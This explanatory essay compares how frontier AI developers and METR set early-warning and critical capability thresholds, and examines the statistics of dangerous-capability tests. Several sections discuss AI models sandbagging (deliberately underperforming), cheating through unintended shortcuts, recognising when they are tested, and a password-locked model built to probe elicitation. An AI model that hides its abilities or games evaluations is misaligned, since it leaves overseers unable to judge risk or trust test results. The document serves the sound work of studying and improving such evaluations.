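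- If scores rise by 20 points, the alert threshold is 55. A model that scores 57 has passed the alert threshold but not the tracked level. By the framework's standard its risk is acceptable today, but the company should prepare for its successor.

The tracked level stays at 60 in both cases, because the speed of progress does not change what a given model can do.

A tracked level works like one of the intermediate doses in the American nuclear regulator's 2026 proposal. At those doses, an employer would take on extra duties even if no worker was likely to reach the dose limit. A tracked level gives the AI company a reason to reduce moderate risks as well as severe ones. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level yet.

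At a tracked level, staff develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. An internal governance body must accept that estimate before outside users get the model. At a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the severe risk to an acceptable level. The framework also recommends how well to protect the model's weights (its learned numerical values) from theft. For the tracked level on human control, staff periodically repeat the risk assessment and include risky uses inside Google, such as building its security systems.

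### What a response plan contains

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff at Google DeepMind assess how close it is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, with outside experts if needed. They then draw up a response plan, which usually centres on two kinds of safeguard:

- Security safeguards prevent people from stealing or altering the weights, for example by limiting who has access to them.
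- Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with the model. Staff may train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, verify users' identities and fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals.

If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable, staff may move the alert threshold instead.

A drug plant also starts by confirming the result, but it writes its response plan before the reading arrives. Google DeepMind writes its plan afterwards, on the grounds that it cannot always foresee which safeguards will suit more capable models. That is a good reason to leave the technical details open, but the framework also sets no deadline for the plan and assigns no one to write it. The company could settle both without knowing anything about future models. For example, it could decide in advance that a named manager will confirm the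 result within a week and that extra security work will start within a month.

The company also has an earlier, lighter check. After a round of post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model, staff may compare the new version with the last one that was fully assessed. They look at features such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run short versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. A large enough increase leads to a full assessment. This check resembles a drug plant's alert level more than the alert threshold does, because its only consequence is further assessment.

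When the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider other developers' models. If a similar public model has few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. No regulator would let a plant release a contaminated batch on the grounds that a competitor's vials were equally contaminated. The cases differ somewhat, because a patient receives one particular vial, while an attacker can choose the least protected model available. But if every developer reasons this way, each has less reason to protect its models better than the most careless competitor does.

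### Anthropic's scheduled risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no alert thresholds. In 2024, the company dropped an earlier buffer defined by computing power. The policy relies instead on a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, staff analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether a capability threshold has been crossed, and explain why they think the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, make the final decision on the report and any plans that depend on it.

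Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) through an argument with eight main claims rather than a reading on a scale. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The listed limitations include the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

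This approach lets staff weigh evidence that no single test captures, and a model that scores just below a threshold still gets attention. But a fixed schedule does not respond to events. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so something that happens the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

Anthropic shortens that wait with two rules for extra reports. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules work like a lower warning level, but staff have to judge what counts as significant.

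The policy has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 is more like a tracked level than an alert threshold, because it marks a serious danger in itself and has its own safeguards.

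The policy sets no lower threshold beneath the one for automated AI research, but suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Anthropic introduced a similar marker in October 2024, when it turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt on their own into a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would need further tests, and staff would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but those safeguards would not yet be compulsory. The checkpoint was in effect an alert level, and the current policy has no such checkpoint.

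Later the company used one of its own models as a marker. By early 2026 it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, according to its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Staff can apply a marker like this without first agreeing on how close a model is to the threshold, but they can't tell from it how much time remains.

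On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

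The two statements are compatible, but they make it harder to tell which duties have begun. For instance, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, but a forecast about future models does not clearly trigger that rule. The company said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. A drug plant doesn't have this difficulty, because each excursion belongs to a particular plate, room and batch. A developer that wants to act on forecasts should specify which duties begin with the forecast and which begin only with an actual model.

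At this threshold, Anthropic's own plans include:

- logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models;
- running ambitious research projects on security;
- testing its models' alignment systematically;
- making its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them.

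The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protecting weights against well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, though it may still choose to pause in other situations.

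### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

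In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets by itself, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs security controls during development and, for weapons and cybersecurity, adequate safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards are required. Google DeepMind is less strict here. If a model reaches the company's critical level for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind must show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before external release, but not before using the model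 internally or developing it further.

For weapons and cybersecurity, High mainly marks a danger in its own right rather than a warning about Critical. For self-improvement, the framework describes High as an earlier milestone, by which OpenAI must have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. A model reaches High in this category when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

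OpenAI uses either of two indicators to define the Critical level for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI research scientist that outperforms humans. The lagging indicator is a new generation of model produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. High, the level below Critical, works much like an alert threshold, but OpenAI does not base the gap between the two levels on how long its preparations will take.

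OpenAI also watches five other abilities that do not yet have thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If staff find sandbagging, they can use an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's ability. Similarly, an employer who suspected that a dosimeter read too low could use a better instrument or a pessimistic estimate of the dose.

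The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company kept two clear thresholds that correspond to specific commitments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the lower levels may have had little practical effect, since nearly every good model would be at least Medium and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. But it argues that the lower levels helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

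The Medium level was a poor alarm because almost every model reached it, but the company could still have used the lower levels to record how models were changing. The recording level in radiation protection has a similar use, since the recorded doses later show whether a worker's exposure is rising.

OpenAI gave a warning about its model Astra in 2026 even though its framework has no alert threshold. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

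The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level, and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A developer has good reason to plan for such an expensive safeguard well before a model needs it.

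Even where OpenAI's framework specifies safeguards, it may not bind the company. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the document and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

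### Meta and METR: simple tests that lead to thorough ones

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets three risk levels (moderate or lower, high, and critical) for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. For each of these dangers, staff write threat scenarios and list the abilities a model would need to carry them out. In one scenario, a small group with little or moderate skill completes the laboratory work for a weapon, and the listed abilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry.

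These abilities provide the early warning. Staff monitor them during training and run further tests as the abilities develop. For example, once a model can write code to a certain standard, staff would typically test whether it poses a cybersecurity risk. This closely matches an alert level, although Meta does not publish the standard.

Meta also records what it expects of a new model. Staff choose comparable models in advance and track the new model against them during training. An unexpectedly good result can prompt more tests even if the model is far from any risk level.

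Meta rates a model high if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios, and then releases it only with safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate or lower. It rates a model critical if continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if releasing it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. A better filter could therefore move a model from critical to high without changing what the model can do. In radiation protection, by contrast, better shielding reduces the dose but leaves the dose limit unchanged. An outsider comparing two of Meta's ratings would need to know whether the model or the safeguards had changed.

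METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Under it, a developer starts with inexpensive benchmarks and must move to thorough testing if its model reaches any score in two sets or has special training on chemical or biological data. One set measures general ability, and the other, the pre-hazard thresholds, covers skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research.

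The template leaves the scores blank but gives reference values. On a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 57.4%. The threshold should be significantly below both. If a developer chose 45%, a model that scored 40% would need no further testing on the basis of this score, but one that scored 48% would need the full evaluation, even though it knows much less than an expert.

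Because exceeding any one score is enough to trigger the warning, each added score makes a false alarm more likely, as each added rule does on a control chart. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of exceeding each of six scores by luck, and the results were independent, it would exceed at least one about 26% of the time. A false alarm matters little if it leads to an evaluation, but it would matter more if the developer had to stop training.

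In the full evaluation, testers look for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do but the model cannot, even after a serious effort at elicitation. The developer also publishes two scores for each hazardous ability. The hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that ability would score. The early warning threshold is lower, and the developer is confident that a model scoring below it lacks the ability. If the indicator is 70 and the threshold is 50, a model that scores 60 probably lacks the ability, but the developer can't be sure.

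That gap allows for uncertainty in measurement, whereas Google DeepMind's safety buffer allows for progress between assessments, which METR deals with separately. Before training a leading model further, the developer must make a case that the next step will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and an outside organisation must approve that case. The developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and sooner for a model trained with four times as much effective computing power. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is adequate, it must halt further development of its leading models until it can.

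### The lower levels compared

| Framework | What staff assess | Lower level | What it triggers | Upper level and main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, alert thresholds | Test results, expert judgement and other evidence | Slightly below a critical level | Closer assessment and a response plan | Critical level: safeguards and a safety case before external release |
| Google DeepMind, tracked levels | Test results and expert judgement | Significant but not severe harm | Safeguards and approval of the remaining risk | The same critical level, where one exists |
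| Anthropic | Tests and a written risk analysis every three to six months | CB-1 for weapons; none for automated research | Safeguards against misuse and theft | CB-2: protection against more uses. Automated research: closer monitoring, security research and outside review |
| OpenAI | Capability tests and review by an advisory group | High | Security controls and, for weapons and hacking, safeguards before release | Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
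| Meta | Benchmarks, expert testing and comparison with similar models | Certain abilities needed for a threat scenario | Further tests | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards before further development too |
| METR's template | Simple benchmarks, then thorough tests | Pre-hazard thresholds | A full evaluation | Hazardous threshold: safeguards, or a halt |

Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind defines a lower level by how far models may advance before the next assessment. CB-1 and most of OpenAI's High levels are thresholds for a lesser danger. They may also give early warning of a greater one, but only if models acquire the less dangerous abilities first and the company has time to prepare before they acquire the more dangerous ones.

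The companies describe their lower levels in words. Anyone can check a count of 60 colonies on a grade C settle plate against the limit of 50, but an outsider with a model's test results cannot tell from these frameworks whether the model has reached an alert threshold or a High level. Words are better suited to a danger that no single test measures, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's judgement. With METR's early warning thresholds, a developer could keep a verbal definition of the danger and also publish the score below which it is confident that a model is safe.

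Google DeepMind, Anthropic and METR do not cite control charts, drug manufacturing or radiation protection as the model for their warning levels. Developers borrow mostly from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which abilities to track, and notes that its own internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* names aviation and nuclear power as examples of the rigour the company hopes to reach. However, it discusses safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough to proceed, rather than where to set a warning level.

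## Checking that capability tests can tell two levels apart

METR's template asks a developer to publish two scores for each dangerous ability. The two scores are useful only if the test can tell them apart. Cleanroom colony counts show how easily people set levels too close together for their measurements to distinguish.

Suppose a developer has a hacking test with 50 independent tasks, an alert level at 60% of tasks solved and an action limit at 70%. A model attempts each task once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from all similar tasks that someone might have written. The standard error of the score is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of tasks. For a true rate of 60%, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the two levels are about 1.4 standard errors apart.

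A model with a true rate of 60% would reach the action limit by chance about one time in ten. A model with a true rate of 70% would score below 60% about one time in twenty, in which case the developer wouldn't even receive an alert.

The developer needs about 216 tasks (0.24/0.0333²) to reduce the standard error to 3.33 points, so that the levels are three standard errors apart. Each of the two mistakes then happens about once in 1,000 tests. A model exactly at the action limit still scores below it about half the time, however long the test is, but with 216 tasks it will almost certainly trigger the alert.

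Error bars can be misleading on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also gives a standard error of zero when a model solves everything or nothing. For example, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 newer hacking challenges, but its true success rate could be above zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, runs from 0% to 23%. The model solved 11 of 12 older challenges (92%), for which the interval runs from 65% to 99%, so its true rate there could be below 70%.

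### Related tasks and repeated runs

Tasks that resemble one another provide less information than independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with school mathematics problems, many of which were variants of the same template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

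The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository. A developer can estimate ρ from earlier models' results. On the software tasks, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread of a typical new system's scores to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

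Suppose the 50 hacking tasks consist of five attacks on each of ten programs, and ρ is 0.2. The variance is then 1.8 times as large as it would be for independent tasks, the standard error rises to 9.3 points, and the 50 tasks give about as much information as 28 independent ones. The developer needs to add programs, because writing more attacks on the same ten could never bring the standard error below 6.9 points.

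Scores also vary because a model does not produce the same answer every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 programming tasks in twelve configurations, running each configuration ten times. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Reducing the models' randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation.

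Averaging several runs of each task reduces this kind of error, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. It does not reduce data noise, the error that comes from having chosen these tasks rather than others. In one of Miller's examples, prediction noise accounts for two thirds of the variance, so repeated runs can remove at most that share. If the hacking test has the same split, ten runs of each task reduce its standard error from 6.9 to 4.4 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 4.0 points, with the two levels 2.5 standard errors apart.

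| Design of the hacking test | Standard error with 50 tasks | Tasks needed to put three standard errors between the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, one run each | 6.9 points | 216 |
| Independent tasks, ten runs each | 4.4 points | 87 |
| Groups of five related tasks, one run each | 9.3 points | 390 |
| Groups of five related tasks, ten runs each | 7.6 points | 260 |

*Standard errors for a true success rate of 60%.*

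With ten runs of each task, the developer needs 87 independent tasks instead of 216. The model has to make 870 attempts instead of 216, but this may be cheaper if experts need days to write each task. Repetition helps much less when the tasks are related.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is the better guide to danger, because attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's 50 tasks. Defining the levels by benchmark accuracy instead would avoid data noise. With ten runs, the standard error would then be only 1.8 points, and the test would easily separate 60% from 70%.

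Some tests use another AI model to grade the answers, which adds error because the verdicts depend on which model the developer chooses and how its instructions are worded. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring this variation made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the true standard errors were two to three times as large. If that were true of the 216-task test, its levels would again be 1.5 standard errors apart or less. Adding tasks would not help, because the same grader would mark them all. Hacking tests can usually avoid this error, since a program can check whether the model obtained a hidden piece of text.

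### Errors that more tasks do not remove

Weak elicitation makes scores too low on every task at once. One common cause is a small budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. In a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The average gain depended heavily on the test:

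- On 12 research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points.
- On 100 expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points.
- On 100 programming tasks, where the usual budget was already as high as 16 million tokens, going to 30 million added 0.3 points.

Each of the two large gains is bigger than the gap between the developer's alert level and action limit. The same model could score 59% with an ordinary budget, which is below the alert level, and 71% with a generous one, which is above the action limit.

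The developer can't add 12 points to every score, because the gains also differed widely between models. Newer models tend to benefit more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. When testers raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimate for the most capable recent models rose from about 2 hours to 14. A correction based on last year's models would probably be too small for this year's.

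A better check is whether the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. Suppose a model solves 56% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 59% within 10 million. That is about 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whereas McFadyen and colleagues describe remaining growth as weak only when it is below 1 point. AISI treats a score that is still rising as a lower bound, and in its hacking tests each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. If this model followed that pattern, it would score 65% with 40 million tokens, so the developer should either respond as if it had reached the alert level or run the larger test.

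The larger test may not be very expensive. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average. At that price, ten attempts at each of 87 tasks would cost about $8,700. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solvable only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Outsiders may also find better prompts and tools after the developer finishes testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or treating a result as valid for a limited time. The developer needs a separate margin for growth in ability from one model to the next.

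A model that cheats by finding an unintended shortcut scores higher than it should. AISI staff read the records of test runs by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results they publish.

A test also stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. The model completed one of them, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences.

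If new models routinely score 98% on the hacking test, the developer knows that they exceed the 70% action limit but not by how much, so the test can't warn of a more serious threshold above that limit. A harder test would show the differences between models again, but 70% on the new test would not mean the same as 70% on the old one. Before retiring the old test, the developer should run several models on both so that it can convert the two levels to scores on the new test.

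### A high score and real harm

A test can also measure the wrong thing accurately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that resembled parts of making a virus. The models of the time did very well on written biology tests, but only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

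The models may still have helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI gave novices a much clearer advantage on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding exercises from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but a developer that relied only on computer-based tests would probably overestimate how much the models of 2025 helped in a laboratory. The gap between test results and real-world help may be smaller for hacking, since real attacks also take place on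 computers.

### Models that recognise a test

A test score is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of AI at work came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Accuracy here is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

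*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it could also be used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Neither result means that the models acted on the difference. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. If a model did deliberately underperform, its score would understate its ability, and adding tasks would only measure that low score more precisely.

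### Calibrating a test against something known

Employers and drug plants can measure the errors of their instruments by testing them on cases with known answers. If a dosimeter reads 4 mSv after a laboratory exposes it to 5 mSv, staff can multiply later readings by 1.25. If a microbiologist puts 50 microbes on a steel surface, presses a plate against it and counts 20 colonies, the method recovers 40% of the microbes. Nobody can prepare an AI model with a known level of ability to cause severe harm, but several partial substitutes exist.

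The simplest check is a control, a case in which the developer knows what the test should show. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method by Kaplan for measuring whether techniques that make models cheaper to run also make their answers worse. Kaplan's method included a comparison of two samples from the same model, where the test should show no difference, and known positive cases, where it should show one. These correspond to an unused plate and a plate with microbes deliberately added.

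A developer could also build a positive case to test elicitation. It would take a model that solves 70% of the hacking tasks and train a copy to fail most of them unless the prompt contains a password. Testers without the password would then try to bring out the copy's full ability. If they raised its score to 56%, they would have recovered 80% of the original model's score.

The developer could then convert its levels into expected scores, much as a hospital converts an intake of iodine into a thyroid reading. At 80% recovery, true rates of 60% and 70% correspond to scores of 48% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the developer would need about 351 independent tasks instead of 216 to keep the scores three standard errors apart. Weak elicitation therefore makes the levels harder to tell apart, even when the developer knows how weak it is.

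The recovery rate might not apply to other models, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one nobody has discovered. Microbiologists have a similar difficulty because laboratory-grown microbes often multiply more readily than those that have survived on a dry cleanroom surface.

Older models can serve as reference points because people have seen what users did with them. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with one that its developer has already judged safe enough to release. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Wang estimates that on a 164-question programming test, two models' scores must differ by 11 points for testers to tell the models apart if they ignore which questions each one solved. If they compare the models question by question and average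 many runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

Comparing a new model with an old one works best for showing that the new model is no more dangerous. If the new model is clearly more capable, the comparison doesn't show how much more harm it could do. A laboratory can expose dosimeters to doses above the legal limit, but a developer has no released model beyond the frontier to compare with.

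Human experts can help fill that gap. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in one of its hacking suites and relied on expert estimates for the rest. However, AI models fail some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. The time an expert takes is therefore only a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model.

Trials like that of Hong and colleagues come closest to measuring what a developer cares about, because they compare what people achieve with and without a model, but they are slow and imprecise. So few participants finished the core tasks that the result was compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from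 6.6%. The researchers published their results about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

One trial also gives only one point of comparison. If a model that scores 55% on the hacking test doubles novices' success in a realistic exercise, the developer still doesn't know how much a model that scores 70% would help them. It would need trials with several models of different abilities. It should also keep the exact version of the model used in each trial, so that whenever it introduces a harder test, it can run those versions on it and find out which scores correspond to the measured effects.

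## Setting warning levels when capability keeps rising

A well-calibrated test is little use if the developer sets its warning levels by the method that suits the vial machine. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and measures each one's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a chosen reliability, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The first five models have time horizons of 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 hours, so the time horizon doubles every four months.

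To draw a control chart of this growth, the developer converts the readings into doublings. Neighbouring models differ by half a doubling. Dividing that by 1.128, as in the school bus example, gives a standard deviation of 0.44 doublings. The upper control limit is three standard deviations above the average of 2 hours, which is 2.5 times the average, or 5 hours. The sixth model has a time horizon of 5.7 hours, so it exceeds the limit, and every later model does too. Each time, staff look for an assignable cause and find only ordinary progress. Updating the baseline doesn't help, because each new model's time horizon is 2.8 times the average of the previous five, and the limit is always 2.5 times that average.

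A stable process gives a false signal about once in 370 readings. When capability keeps rising, every reading gives a signal, so staff learn nothing from it about any particular model.

### Charts that follow a trend

Manufacturers have a milder version of this problem, because tools wear and drugs degrade. In 1969 Mandel proposed the regression control chart for measurements that depend on another known quantity. Staff fit a straight line to past readings and draw the control limits parallel to it, so the limits rise or fall with the line. Hayati (2017), in *Regression control chart for two related variables*, calls the method a forgotten lesson and says it combines linear regression with Shewhart's theory.

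For the AI developer, the known quantity is the release date. Suppose models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The upper limit is then 1.5 doublings above the trend, so a model triggers a signal only if it is more than six months ahead. The limit for the sixth model would be about 16 hours instead of 5.

The trend line is uncertain, and the uncertainty grows the further the developer extends it. For a new reading at time x, the standard error is s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S), where s is the scatter, n the number of past models, x̄ their average release date and S the sum of the squared differences between each release date and x̄. With six models released two months apart, a forecast for six months after the last one has a standard error of 1.7s. The limit is then about ten months ahead of the trend instead of six.

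Factories use similar charts for tool wear. Suppose a valve wears steadily, and the vial machine's average fill rises by 0.01 ml a day. The specification allows 9.70 to 10.30 ml, and the standard deviation is 0.05 ml. To keep the average three standard deviations inside the specification, engineers can start it at 9.85 ml and replace the valve when it reaches 10.15 ml, 30 days later. Sloping limits around the expected line would reveal a valve that wears unusually fast. If staff check the average only every five days, they should replace the valve at 10.10 ml, because the average could rise another 0.05 ml before the next check. That 0.05 ml is a safety buffer like Google DeepMind's. A new valve returns the average to 9.85 ml, but AI developers have no equivalent reset.

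An ordinary chart is slow to detect an unexpected drift. If the machine's average starts to rise by 0.005 ml an hour, a three-sigma chart takes about 18 readings to signal, and by then the average has moved 0.09 ml. Some factories also treat six readings in a row, each higher than the last, as a signal. This hardly helps, because chance differences between neighbouring vials are much larger than the drift. Any six consecutive readings from the drifting machine have about a 1 in 330 chance of rising in order, compared with 1 in 720 for a steady machine. Davis and Woodall studied such trend rules in 1988 and found them ineffective.

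When drug makers test how well a medicine keeps, they look for departures from the trend of earlier batches. Suppose earlier batches lost 0.2 percentage points of their strength a month, results varied around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the specification requires at least 95%. After six months, a new batch should be within three standard deviations, or 0.9 points, of 98.8%. If it is at 97.0%, it meets the specification but is out of trend. At that rate of loss it would fall to 95% after 10 months instead of 25, perhaps long before the expiry date on the label. Drug makers can compare a single result with those of earlier batches at the same age, or compare the batch's rate of loss with that of earlier batches.

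All these methods detect departures from a trend, but a model can become dangerous while staying on it. If the developer's models stay on the trend line, they will reach a time horizon of 100 hours about 27 months after the first one, and the regression chart will never signal. For the same reason, drug plants keep the 95% specification as well as the out-of-trend rule. They can also learn from many earlier batches that lost strength in the same way, whereas a developer has only one history of progress.

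### Anthropic's test of a doubled rate of progress

Among the frameworks described earlier, Anthropic's comes closest to a trend chart. One way to meet its research threshold is if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress", which Anthropic defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate within one year. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a total gain of ninefold. At double the rate, the gain is 81-fold. For the developer above, an eightfold yearly gain would become 64-fold, and the doubling time would fall from four months to two.

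The new rate must be double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Unlike a cleanroom's recalculated alert level, this baseline can't creep upwards as faster years enter the record. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the increase.

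Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the pace may now take a speed-up of about ten times. These are rough estimates, but if staff reported in a survey that they were working twice as fast, that speed-up would still be far below the threshold.

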